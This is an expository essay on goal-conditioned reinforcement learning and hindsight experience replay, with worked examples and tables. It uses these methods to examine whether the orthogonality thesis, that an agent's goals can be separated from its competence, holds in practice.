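# Hindsight relabeling and goal-conditioned agents as evidence that goals can be separated from competence

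## The orthogonality thesis and agents that are given a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score of its performance. Most such programs learn to do one thing, but a goal-conditioned agent takes its goal as an input, along with information about the current situation. The same trained network can therefore push a box to the left side of a table on one run and to the right side on the next. Hindsight relabeling is a method for training such agents when success is rare. The training program treats whatever outcome an attempt reached as though it had been the goal. Both techniques come from engineering, but they bear on an older question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence about whether a system's level of ability limits the goals it can pursue. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that ability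 places almost no limit on those goals.

### A claim about what is possible

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the thesis and gave it its usual wording, that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and he argues that such skill can serve any end. His examples are deliberately odd, such as a machine whose one fundamental aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Another, taken from Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom's argument requires only that such a man could still plan superbly.

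Bostrom qualifies the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A set of motivations may also have to be "functionally integrated" with an agent's decision-making before the agent counts as having them. This last condition matters a good deal for agents that receive their goals from outside. Bostrom adds in a footnote that he is talking about logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might be hard in practice.

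Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He grants that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, like the wish to be much less efficient, and some are so complex that the agent would need twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. He excludes both kinds and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with the goals that remain. He does not try to show that goals and intelligence vary freely as an agent develops.

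Armstrong's argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. No computer could run AIXI, so he moves to agents that could physically exist by imagining that an AIXI-like designer with some goal G sets out to build a realistic machine to pursue G. He then shifts the burden of proof to anyone who denies the thesis. They must hold that for some goal G no efficient real-world agent is possible, that a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail to build one, and that no pattern of reinforcement learning could train one. Armstrong concedes that the later claims follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is, so they serve more to make the argument vivid than to add evidence. He also concedes that, for agents people could actually build, his arguments make the thesis more likely but don't prove it.

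Neither author argues that a highly intelligent machine is as likely to have one goal as another, though "orthogonal" is easily read as "uncorrelated". Bostrom thinks a machine with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values, which makes some goals more likely than others. He also thinks one could often predict a machine's goal from knowing who built it and what they wanted. The thesis could still be true even if every engineer reliably built only benevolent machines.

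The thesis requires only that for every goal there could be some capable agent that pursues it. A thousand capable robots, each with one fixed purpose, would be consistent with this property, which can be called orthogonality in design. It can be confused with orthogonality at runtime, a stronger property that a single finished agent has if it can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. The thesis could hold even if no agent had this stronger property, perhaps because such flexibility takes too much computation. The reverse inference looks much safer. If one capable agent could take up any goal on request, then for each goal there would be a capable agent with that goal, namely this one after the request. Goal-conditioned agents are interesting because they seem to be a small working example of such an agent.

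### A robot arm and a box

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to move a box five centimetres wide across a table to a marked spot. They locked the gripper's fingers, so the arm could not pick the box up and had to push or roll it.

The *state* is the full situation at one moment: the angles and speeds of the joints, and the position, rotation and velocity of the box. An *action* is a short list of numbers that specifies where the gripper should go next, at most five centimetres away along each axis. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, here a small neural network. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that in this task is 0 if the box lies within a fixed tolerance of the spot and −1 otherwise. An *episode*, or attempt, is a run of these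 steps from a fresh start.

The agent's objective, in the standard formulation that Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out, is to find a policy with the highest expected *return*. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones usually discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Andrychowicz and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.98, so a reward fifty steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

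The agent can't know an action's return when it takes the action, so it learns a *value function*, written Q(s, a), which estimates the return to expect after action a in state s. The value of an action should equal the reward it brings plus γ times the value of the policy's next action, and training consists largely of reducing the difference between the two. Once the agent has found that a certain push brings the box onto the spot, the state just before that push acquires a high value, then the state before that, and so on backwards. In the method the researchers used for the arm, one network (the critic) learns these values, and training adjusts a second network (the actor, which is the policy) toward actions with higher values.

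The training program stores each of the arm's steps in a *replay buffer*, as a record of state, action, reward and next state. The buffer holds a million records, and the program trains the networks on random batches of them, so it can use a record more than once. Most of the records come from earlier versions of the policy, and all of them come from a version with random noise added to make the arm try new things. The agent must therefore learn about one policy from data that another produced, which is called *off-policy* learning. The lecture notes *Off-Policy Learning* distinguish the target policy, whose value the agent is estimating, from the behaviour policy, which generates the experience. The main requirement is coverage, meaning that the behaviour policy must at least sometimes do whatever the target policy would do.

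Off-policy learning matters for separating goals from skill because it lets an agent use experience from pursuing one goal to learn about another. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that this works because the goal influences the agent's actions but not the dynamics of the environment. For example, a box responds to a given shove in the same way whatever goal the arm was pursuing.

### When the reward carries no information

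A reward of −1 everywhere except at the goal is a *sparse* reward. It is appealing because it specifies only what the designer wants, but the agent can't learn from it while every attempt fails. Every record in the buffer then has a reward of −1, and with a discount factor of 0.98, the only value consistent with those records is −1/(1 − 0.98), or −50, for every action in every state (−1 + 0.98 × −50 = −50). Even if the critic learns this value perfectly, no action scores better than any other, so the actor has no direction in which to improve. According to *Competitive Experience Replay* (2019), learning depends on differences among the rewards that an agent meets, and random exploration is unlikely to produce any if the goal is hard to reach.

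A toy problem built by Andrychowicz and colleagues shows how much luck this takes. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one of them, and the agent must turn a random starting row into a random target row within n steps. With 13 bits there are 8,192 possible rows, and an attempt that visits 14 of them has about one chance in 600 of including the target. An ordinary learner could solve the problem only up to 13 bits. With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion rows, and the chance falls below one in 26 billion. The researchers argue that better exploration would not help, because the agent already visits many different states and there are too many to search.

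Trained by the same method with the sparse reward and no relabeling, the arm also failed to push the box, slide a puck to a distant target, or lift a box to a point in the air. Adding a bonus for visiting rarely seen states led to some progress on sliding but none on pushing or lifting.

The traditional remedy is to *shape* the reward so that the agent gets some of it for moving closer to the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several rewards based on the distance between box and target, and these also failed on all three tasks. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, since a clumsy arm often knocks it the wrong way and loses reward. The researchers tried only simple forms of shaping, and more elaborate ones do work. They mention an earlier brick-stacking system whose designers had to balance five terms in the reward. But a reward like that contains a good deal of human knowledge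 about one task. If every new goal needed its own hand-made reward, much of the apparent flexibility of an agent with many goals would come from the people who wrote the rewards.

Learning is still difficult after a first success. Suppose the box comes to rest on the spot after forty steps. Perhaps two pushes moved it there, another undid part of their progress, and the remaining movements made no difference. Working out which actions deserve credit is the *credit assignment* problem, which Pignatelli and colleagues trace to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and define as learning the influence of an action over an outcome from a finite amount of experience. Delay makes this hard, and so does luck, because a careless push that happened to succeed looks the same in the record as a skilful one. Closeness in time to the reward is a poor guide. In one of their examples, the agent's first choice alone determines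 whether it will be rewarded, and its later choices have no effect. The usual tools for the problem are value functions, which pass credit backwards from the reward and so can only help once there has been some reward.

### An agent with a slot for the goal

So far the marked spot has been a fixed part of the task, but it can instead be an input to the network. The policy then takes both the state s and a goal g, and the value function becomes Q(s, a, g), the expected return from action a in state s if the goal is g. In the pushing task, g is a position in space, given by three numbers, and the training program draws a new one for each attempt. The reward for each goal is 0 in any state that satisfies it and −1 in all others.

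An agent of this kind looks like direct evidence for the orthogonality thesis, and it fills a gap in the existing arguments. Armstrong notes that the thesis is trivially true of programs that maximise an explicit utility function (a formula that scores outcomes), because a programmer could replace the formula with another. He sets that design aside and treats neural networks, which generally have no such part to replace, as a harder case that needs other arguments, mostly thought experiments. A goal-conditioned policy is a neural network that does have a replaceable part. If three numbers at the input are changed and every weight stays the same, the arm pushes the box somewhere else, perhaps just as well as before. In Bostrom's picture of intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes, this would be movement along the goal axis with no change in intelligence.

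How strongly the demonstration supports the orthogonality thesis depends on three questions, the first of which is how wide a range of goals the agent can be given. The arm accepts positions for a box, and in training these all lie within a square thirty centimetres across. Andrychowicz and colleagues allow for any goal that can be expressed as a yes-or-no test on the current state. That range is far broader, but it leaves out goals that concern history, such as touching each corner of the table before bringing the box back. Bostrom's thesis is supposed to cover goals as varied as counting grains of sand and calculating the digits of pi, so a result about box positions supports it only to the extent that box positions resemble goals in general.

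A goal-conditioned agent may not use a shared competence across its goals. A file of a thousand separate policies, with the goal serving as an index number, would look from outside like a single flexible agent. It would show that a thousand specialists can exist, which is orthogonality in design over a small range, but it would not show whether different goals can draw on a common skill. Performance on goals that never came up in training can distinguish the two cases, because the file has no policy for those goals.

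The remaining question is whether the input is the agent's own goal. By Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A well-trained arm passes if the target is fixed and only the box's starting position varies, because the box ends up on the same spot each time. But if the target coordinates count among the starting conditions, the box ends up somewhere different for every setting, and the only constant is that it goes where the coordinates specify. On that reading, the arm has had one goal since training ended, which is to comply with its input. The input may still count as a goal of the larger system. Armstrong compares an employee who carries out all sorts of instructions for a wage, and he would count employer and employee, fused into one program, as a single agent with the employer's goal. It is less clear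 whether three input numbers meet Bostrom's condition of functional integration. They shape every movement the arm makes, but the arm does nothing to preserve them and will push just as readily toward whatever numbers replace them.

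## One value function for many goals

The robot arm in *Hindsight Experience Replay* learned a single value function, Q(s, a, g), that covered every target position. This design was only two years old at the time. Earlier agents kept a separate set of values for each goal, which made them more like collections of separate policies than agents with one shared skill.

### A table of distances

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented DG-learning (short for "distance to goal"), an algorithm for agents whose goal changes while they operate, such as a delivery robot that people send to one place after another. Someone gives the agent a goal instead of a reward function, and the goal must be a single situation that the agent could be in. The agent learns DG(s, a, g), the expected number of steps from situation s to goal g if it starts with action a and acts as well as possible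 afterwards. It then takes the action with the smallest DG value.

Suppose the agent takes action a in situation s and ends up in s′. The learning rule moves the old estimate part of the way toward a new one:

DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) · DG(s, a, g) + α · [1 + min DG(s′, a′, g)]

The minimum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. DG is zero at the goal. In words, the distance from the current state is one step plus the distance from the next state.

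In this rule, g can be any goal, not only the one the agent was pursuing. In a companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling points out that the update depends on how s, a and s′ are related, and that the goal matters "only for bookkeeping purposes". After each step the agent can therefore apply the rule to every goal in its table, which Kaelbling calls all-goals updating. A robot that sets out for the mail room and strays into the kitchen learns something about how to get to the kitchen. With this addition, DG-learning coped with changing goals using about a tenth of the data needed by Q-learning, a standard method that learns values for one fixed reward.

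DG-learning takes a lot of memory and computation. On a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, Q-learning stores 400 numbers and DG-learning stores 40,000. On a grid of 10,000 squares, DG-learning stores 400 million. Kaelbling suggested updating only some of the goals at each step if updating them all took too much computation. She also tried grouping situations around landmarks, so that the agent stored distances only to nearby situations and neighbouring landmarks. On a small grid, this version learned faster at first but ended up with somewhat worse routes. *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* (Veeriah, Oh and Singh, 2018) later explored updating many goals at a time in deep neural networks. Updating all goals remains unusual, and *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) notes that researchers have often considered it computationally demanding or infeasible.

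A DG-learning agent can switch to any goal in its goal space at runtime, which gives it a limited form of orthogonality. But it learns each goal separately. Each goal has its own slice of the table, and although the agent updates every slice from the same experience, the values in one slice never affect those in another. Kaelbling likewise notes that all-goals updating does not speed up learning for the goal the agent is currently pursuing.

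### A separate learner for each goal

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) kept the separate learners but allowed a much wider range of goals. Horde is a system of many small learning programs, called demons, that run on one robot and learn from the same stream of sensor readings. Each demon estimates one *general value function*. Four functions define it: a policy to follow, a reward to add up at each step, a rule for when to stop, and a final reward on stopping. The designer can choose all four independently of the robot's main task.

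For example, one demon estimated how long the robot would take to hit an obstacle. Its policy was always to drive forward, its reward was 1 per step, and the count ended when the front infrared sensor's reading passed a threshold, so the total reward was the number of steps until impact. The value function was a forecast of this number, which nobody wanted the robot to make large or small. A value function guides behaviour only if some policy uses it to choose actions. Sutton and colleagues call a demon a *control demon* if its policy always takes the action with the highest value by its own estimate.

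Their main test of control demons used a wheeled robot that turned left, turned right or stopped at random for 100,000 steps, or a little under three hours. Eight demons learned from this same experience, each with a different sensor reading as its reward. The researchers occasionally paused learning and gave one demon control of the robot. By the end, all eight performed close to the best possible level. When the reward was a proximity sensor's reading, the robot turned to the angle where that reading was highest and stopped, and when the reward was wheel speed, it spun continuously. When the robot followed a single policy while learning it, learning took about 25,000 steps, so learning all eight one after another would have taken about twice as long. In another experiment, a demon learned to drive toward a bright light from eight and a half hours of random wandering.

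These results show that experience gathered without a goal can serve many goals. They are weaker evidence of a common competence, because each of the eight demons had its own set of weights, even though all received the same description of the robot's sensors. A ninth goal would require a new demon that learned from scratch, though it could learn from saved data without running the robot again.

### Making the goal an input

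Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) at Google DeepMind replaced the collection of value functions with a single one in *Universal Value Function Approximators*. They argue that goals often have as much structure as states do. For example, two neighbouring squares on a grid are about equally far from most other places, so an agent that knows how to reach one knows most of what it needs to reach the other. A system that learns each goal separately can't use this structure. A universal value function approximator, or UVFA, is one function V(s, g) with one set of adjustable parameters, which estimates how good state s is for achieving goal g.

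Each goal g comes with a *pseudo-reward* R_g, which takes the place of the environment's own reward, and a *pseudo-discount* γ_g, which takes the place of the fixed discount factor. In most of the experiments the goal is a state to reach, and the definitions are then simple:

R_g(s, a, s′) = 1 if s′ = g, and 0 otherwise

γ_g(s) = 0 if s = g, and the ordinary discount factor γ otherwise

The pseudo-discount of 0 at the goal means that nothing after arrival counts. It marks the end of the attempt as far as that goal is concerned, even if the agent carries on moving. The value of an action is then the expected pseudo-reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

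Q_g(s, a) = E[R_g(s, a, s′) + γ_g(s′) · V_g(s′)]

If the next step is certain to reach the goal, the value is 1. If the environment is deterministic and the shortest route takes k steps, the value is γᵏ⁻¹. This is Kaelbling's distance in another form, with shorter distances giving higher values.

The most direct network for this job takes the state and the goal side by side as one long input and outputs a value. Schaul and colleagues mostly used a *two-stream* design instead. One network, φ, turns the state into a short list of n numbers, called an embedding. Another network, ψ, turns the goal into its own list of n numbers. A simple function then combines the two lists, usually the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

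V(s, g) = φ(s) · ψ(g) = φ₁(s)ψ₁(g) + φ₂(s)ψ₂(g) + … + φₙ(s)ψₙ(g)

If goals are states, the networks that process the state and the goal can share their first layers, so features learned for a place when the agent is there can also be used when that place is the goal.

### Training by factorizing a table

The two-stream design allows a faster training method, which starts from a table of values with a row for each state and a column for each goal. In a small example, a single door connects two rooms. States A, B and C are squares in the left room, one, two and three steps from the door. Goals X, Y and Z are squares in the right room, one, two and three steps beyond the door. X is two steps from A. With a discount factor of one half, the value of X from A is 1/2, and each further step halves the value. The value of Z from C is missing from the table.

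| | Goal X | Goal Y | Goal Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| State B | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| State C | 1/8 | 1/16 | ? |

Every route passes through the door, so each value is the product of a number for the state and a number for the goal. If states A, B and C have the numbers 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and goals X, Y and Z have 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, multiplying them gives all eight known entries. The missing entry, from C to Z, comes out as 1/32, which is correct for a journey of six steps.

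One number per state and one per goal are enough here only because the table leaves out journeys within a room, which don't use the door. If the table included them, each state and each goal would need a list of numbers, and a dot product would combine the two lists. The length of these lists is the *rank* of the factorization.

The first stage of training finds the lists. Each list is tied to a particular row or column, and the procedure has not yet used any information about what the states or goals look like. In the second stage, φ learns to produce each state's list from a description of the state, such as an image, and ψ learns to do the same for goals. The network can then handle new goals, because ψ can produce a list for a goal that never had a column in the table. An optional third stage trains both networks together on the values themselves. On a small grid, Schaul and colleagues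 found the two-stage method about ten times faster than training the whole network directly on the values, and in their slides they report a speed-up of between 10 and 100 times.

### Tests on new goals

In the first experiments, the researchers supplied the correct values for some pairs of states and goals and measured how well the UVFA estimated the rest. This tests generalization, but not whether an agent could find the values by itself. The main measure was *policy quality*, the discounted reward an agent earns by acting on the estimated values, scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1.

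In a grid of four rooms, policy quality reached the optimal level at a low rank, while the error in the values kept falling as the rank rose. An agent only has to order its actions correctly by value, and fairly rough values are enough for that. With three numbers per state and goal, one appeared to separate the middles of rooms from their corners, and the other two together appeared to indicate the room. At rank 7, policy quality declined gradually as Schaul and colleagues withheld more of the table's entries. This was still a fairly easy test, since it involved new pairings of familiar states and goals.

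The next test was in Lava World, a grid with squares that kill the agent, where the network received states and goals as simple images. The researchers trained the network on a random half of the possible goals, again at rank 7, and tested it on the other half. The values it produced for the unseen goals were good enough to act on, so the UVFA did more than store a separate policy for each goal. But because the split was random, most of the unseen goals were probably right beside a trained one.

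In a harder test, the new goals had no training goals nearby. Schaul and colleagues trained a UVFA on goals in only three rooms of the four-room grid, then gave it goals in the fourth. The training data included the fourth room's squares as states, so the network had information about how to leave that room but none about how to enter it. The state and goal streams shared features, which allowed some knowledge to transfer from states to goals. Policy quality in the fourth room was 24%, plus or minus 8 points. Schaul and colleagues describe the policy as likely to reach the test goals. They may be right, since the score penalises slow routes, but most of the agent's competence still did not carry over. Researchers have since run similar tests of larger goal-conditioned agents on unfamiliar goals.

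In a three-room Lava World, a UVFA that had already learned one set of goals performed well on a new set after about 1,000 samples, while an identical network that started from scratch needed about 100,000. What the network had learned from the old goals helped it learn the new ones, even where it was not enough to reach them without further training.

The researchers also tried learning values from rewards instead of supplying them. In the Atari game Ms Pacman, they treated eating each pellet as a separate goal, represented by the pellet's two screen coordinates. They trained a Horde of 150 demons on the screen image and fitted a UVFA to the values of 29 of them. They then compared the UVFA's predictions for five other pellets with those of the demons trained on those pellets. Schaul and colleagues conclude that a UVFA built from a small Horde can approximate the knowledge of a much larger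 one. Their evidence is mainly a visual comparison of value maps, and the demons' values were only estimates. They call the resulting policies "decent" based on preliminary tests, for which they report no numbers.

The UVFA can also learn without the Horde by updating from its own estimates at the next state, much as the critic in the box-pushing experiment later did. Schaul and colleagues found that this method was prone to instability. In a two-room Lava World, the UVFA never quite reached optimal behaviour, but it generalised well once trained on about a quarter of the possible state-goal pairs.

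### What the factorization separates

In the formula φ(s) · ψ(g), the goal has its own part of the network, and changing the goal leaves φ(s) unchanged. This resembles the orthogonality thesis, but the formula doesn't fully separate the agent's knowledge from its goal, because the goal embedding ψ(g) contains more than the goal.

In the example of the two rooms, Z's number is 1/8 because the building's layout puts Z three steps from the door. If a new wall made that route five steps long, the correct number would be 1/32. The goal would still be to reach Z, but an agent that still used 1/8 would misjudge the distance. Some of the agent's competence is therefore stored in the goal embedding. This fits the embeddings that Schaul and colleagues plotted for a one-room Lava World, where the goal embeddings reproduced the room's loop and dead end just as the state embeddings did.

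The boundary between the two factors is also partly arbitrary, because the values in the table don't determine a single correct split between knowledge and purpose. Doubling the numbers for A, B and C and halving those for X, Y and Z leaves every value unchanged, and longer lists can be adjusted in many more ways with the same result. Successor features, a later technique, instead separate what a policy will encounter from how much each thing it encounters is worth.

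The input to ψ, such as a pellet's coordinates or a picture of the desired state, is a better candidate for the goal itself because it does not change if someone builds a wall. On its own, though, the input is only numbers. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact representation paired with a function that measures progress toward it. In the standard setting it describes, engineers choose the set of goals in advance and provide the reward function for each. Training connects the representation to the reward function, and afterwards an operator can change only the representation. For example, an operator can give the Ms Pacman network any pair of coordinates, but cannot use coordinates to tell it to stay away from the ghosts.

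In principle a UVFA could accept much broader goals, and Schaul and colleagues mention sets of states and also vectors that stand for arbitrary pseudo-rewards. Their experiments cover only single states and pellets, and they say they "side-step the thorny issue of where goals come from" and how to represent them. They also distinguish a change of goal, which alters only the reward, from a change of task, which may alter how the world responds to actions, and their results concern changes of goal within a single world.

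The Horde and UVFA experiments suggest a trade-off between how varied an agent's goals are and how much competence those goals share. Horde's goals were more varied, including facing a wall and spinning on the spot, but each demon learned its goal alone. The UVFA shared what it learned among its goals, which were all places to reach or pellets to eat. The sharing worked best where goals were closely similar, and much less well in the fourth room. Quite different goals could still draw on the same knowledge of how a robot moves, but a network would have to learn that knowledge in a form independent of its training goals, and the UVFA experiments did not test for this.

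## Hindsight relabeling of failed attempts

A goal input does not help an agent that never succeeds. The box-pushing arm received its target as an input but learned nothing from sparse rewards until the training program changed the goals attached to its past experience. Andrychowicz and colleagues explain the idea with a hockey player whose shot passes the net on the right. An ordinary learning algorithm would learn little from the miss except that the shot was bad. The same shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right, and the player could learn from that as well. *Hindsight experience replay* (HER) applies this reasoning to the records in a replay buffer.

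### The algorithm

HER alternates between collecting experience and training:

1. The training program draws a starting state and a desired goal, and the agent acts until the attempt ends.
2. The program stores every step in the replay buffer, together with the desired goal and the reward for that goal.
3. It picks one or more substitute goals. In the simplest version there is only one, the goal that the attempt's final state satisfies.
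4. It stores every step again with each substitute goal, and recomputes the reward as if the agent had been pursuing that goal all along.
5. It trains the networks on random batches from the buffer, which mix original and relabeled records.

In the three-bit version of the bit-flipping problem, the agent starts at 000 and its goal is 111. It flips the first bit, then the third, then the first again, ending at 001. The reward for each step depends on the state it leads to.

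| State | Action | Next state | Reward if the goal is 111 | Reward if the goal is 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | flip bit 1 | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| 100 | flip bit 3 | 101 | −1 | −1 |
| 101 | flip bit 1 | 001 | −1 | 0 |

With the original goal, every reward is −1, so the rewards don't distinguish one action from another. When the goal is changed to 001, the last action gets a higher reward than the others, and the agent can learn to flip the first bit in state 101 if the goal is 001.

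Value then passes from later actions to earlier ones, as usual. For simplicity, this example assumes that an attempt ends as soon as it reaches its goal. For the goal 001, the last action has a value of 0, the one before it −1, and the first −1 + 0.98 × −1 = −1.98. The first action was a detour, since flipping the third bit alone turns 000 into 001. If the agent ever tries that flip from 000, it will learn that the flip has a value of 0, which is higher than −1.98, and will stop taking the detour. An attempt can therefore be useful for learning even if it reaches its substitute goal inefficiently.

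HER requires an off-policy learning algorithm, because the records for the goal 001 come from an agent that was trying to reach 111. Every goal needs a test of whether a given state satisfies it. The program also needs a map from states to goals, so that it can find a goal that the final state satisfies. For bits, the map returns the state itself. For the arm, it returns only the position of the box. Such a map is easy to write when goals are positions, and harder when they are instructions in words. The policy must also receive the goal as an input. In *Hindsight Task Relabelling*, Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez (2021) studied agents that instead have to infer a hidden task from experience. They had to change the training procedure before relabeling would work for these agents, because if each attempt got its own substitute task, the agent would be trying to infer one task from evidence about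 several.

The last requirement is that the goal must not affect how the world responds to actions. A goalkeeper who can read the player's aim violates this requirement, because the goalkeeper might respond differently to the same shot if the player had been aiming elsewhere. HER makes practical use of the separation between facts about the world and an agent's purpose in gathering them.

### What becomes less sparse

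Relabeling changes the mix of goals in the training data. The program pairs attempts with goals that they met, so the success test has a positive result more often. In the simplest version of HER, the buffer holds each attempt twice, and the second copy contains at least one success. The test itself stays the same and gives no credit for getting close, so an agent that is asked for 111 still receives −1 at every step until it gets there. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) describes relabeling as effectively turning a sparse reward problem into a dense one. This is a common description, but the reward itself does not become denser. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) more accurately says that relabeling raises the density of positive learning signals and preserves the meaning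 of the original task.

*Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Kucukelbir, 2021) illustrates the size of the gain with a model problem. The agent takes one of k possible actions and succeeds if it matches the goal, which is also one of k. An untrained agent succeeds with probability 1/k. If it estimates from one attempt how to improve its policy, the relative error of the estimate grows in proportion to k. If the program relabels each action with the goal that it matches, every attempt is informative and the error grows only with the square root of k. Averaging over more attempts reduces the error slowly, so the agent needs on the order of k² attempts without relabeling and k with it. With 1,000 goals, that is on the order of a million attempts without relabeling and a thousand with it. Tang and Kucukelbir interpret relabeling as a case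 of *importance sampling*, a statistical technique that draws rare events more often than they occur and then adjusts the calculation to compensate.

More successes in the data do not always mean more information. If the arm never touches the box, the box ends where it started. When that position becomes the substitute goal, every step earns a reward of 0, which gives the critic no more to compare than a reward of −1 at every step. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, measured the share of attempts in which the achieved goal changed between start and finish. A rise in this share often came before a rise in the success rate. So the arm must still bump into the box by luck, even though HER removes the need to hit the target that way. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) points out that HER also learns only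 about goals on the path the agent took. This becomes a serious problem for goals too distant to reach by chance.

### Results on bits and boxes

In Andrychowicz and colleagues' bit-flipping experiment, the learner easily solved the problem with up to 50 bits when it used hindsight experience replay (HER), compared with up to 13 bits without it. There are about 1.1 quadrillion rows of 50 bits, and the training schedule allowed for fewer than 100 million steps, so almost all the targets the agent was given were ones it had never reached. Learning a separate policy for each row could not have produced this result, so the network must have learned something that applied across goals. That was simple to learn, though, since flipping any bit that differs from the target always works.

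The robot tasks were pushing, sliding, and pick-and-place, which meant lifting a box into the air. They were harder, but with HER the arm solved all three almost perfectly. In sliding, the target lay beyond the arm's reach on a slippery surface, so the arm had to hit the puck with just enough force for it to stop in the right place. An attempt succeeded if the object ended within 7 centimetres of the target, or 20 centimetres for sliding.

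For pick-and-place, the researchers also started half of the training attempts from a single recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. They later found this unnecessary if some targets were on the table and others in the air. Practice with targets that the arm could reach by pushing the box apparently helped it learn to reach those that required lifting.

The choice of substitute goals mattered most for sliding. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four strategies:

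- *final* uses the goal achieved at the end of the attempt;
- *future* uses goals achieved later in the same attempt than the step in question;
- *episode* uses goals achieved at any time in the same attempt;
- *random* uses goals achieved at any time in training.

All the strategies except *random* solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly. *Future* with four or eight substitute goals per step worked best, and it was the only strategy that came close to solving sliding. Performance fell with more than eight because too few records with the original goals remained in the buffer. *Random* probably did worse because the current attempt did not reach most goals from other attempts, so relabeling with them mainly adds more failures.

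The distance-based shaped rewards that had failed without HER's relabeling also failed with it on all three tasks. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is a mismatch between what such a reward measures at each step and the criterion for success, which is whether the object is near the target at the end.

Two rewards that express the same preference can produce very different agents. Zhang and Stadie replaced the rewards of −1 and 0 with 0 and 1. This adds 1 to every reward, which in theory raises all values by the same constant and leaves the best policy unchanged. In robot-arm tasks of the same family, the agent learned with −1 and 0, but with 0 and 1 the values grew so large that learning broke down. Zhang and Stadie call the original rewards crucial, although the two versions did about equally well in five other tasks, where the agent chose from a fixed list of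 actions. The robot-arm result shows that whether a training method produces a capable agent can depend on how someone writes the goal down, but it doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis.

The researchers put the simulated pick-and-place policy on a physical robot and used a separate network to estimate the box's position from camera images. The policy succeeded in two out of five trials, because it had been trained on exact positions and small errors in the estimates made it fail. After they retrained it in simulation with about one centimetre of random noise added to its observations, it succeeded in five out of five. Five trials are very few, but the change suggests that the first failures came from perception and not from how the policy handled goals.

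### Training on many goals to reach one

Andrychowicz and colleagues also repeated the three robot experiments with the same target in every attempt. HER still did much better than ordinary training, although an engineer who wanted the box only at that target would have no use for the substitute goals. HER learned faster in the earlier experiments, where the desired goal varied from attempt to attempt, so the researchers advise training on many goals even if only one matters.

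This result is some of the best evidence so far that goal-conditioned agents use the same competence for different goals. Kaelbling's table of distances kept separate values for each goal, but a neural network uses the same weights for every goal. Reaching the box with the gripper and moving it in a predictable direction are useful for any target, and an agent that practises with many targets gets more successful practice at both. If each goal needed its own skill, extra goals should have slowed the network's learning.

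Another possible explanation is that the arm gathered more varied experience when it had more varied targets. The experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of shared weights. It also only compares learning curves from two sets of runs, and the goals were all positions of one object, so the result doesn't show that practice at any goal helps with any other. Within this small family of goals, though, fixing the goal in advance made the skill harder to acquire.

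### Hindsight bias

Relabeling can make an agent overestimate how likely a risky action is to succeed. Suppose an action leads to outcome A one time in ten. The agent tries it 1,000 times, and in half of those tries A is the desired goal. Of these 500 tries, 50 succeed, which gives the correct estimate of 10%. The action also reaches A in 50 of the other 500 tries. When the program copies every try and relabels the copy with the outcome it reached, 100 copies receive the goal A, and all of them count as successes because their goal was set to match their outcome.

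| Data about goal A | Tries | Successes | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A was the desired goal | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Relabeled copies | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Both together | 600 | 150 | 25% |

The estimate is now two and a half times too high. The other 900 tries were stored with the goals they happened to reach, so they never count as failures to reach A. This overestimate, called *hindsight bias*, arises because the program chooses the goal after seeing the outcome. If the program had copied all 1,000 tries with the goal A, whatever their outcome, the data would contain 150 successes in 1,500 tries, which is again 10%. Kaelbling's all-goals updating avoids the bias because it uses every try to update every goal.

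The bias is largest for actions that the agent rarely tried with the goal in question. This unevenness matters because the agent only has to rank its actions, and a bias that raised all estimates equally would do little harm. Suppose A had been the desired goal in only 10 of the 1,000 tries. The data would contain one direct success in 10 tries plus 100 relabeled successes, for an estimate of 92%. Suppose the agent also tried a second action 1,000 times, always with A as the goal, and reached A 80% of the time. Its estimate would be 1,600 successes in 1,800, or 89%, and the agent would choose the worse action. More tries of the first action with A as the goal would correct this ranking, although the estimate for that action would never fall below about 18%.

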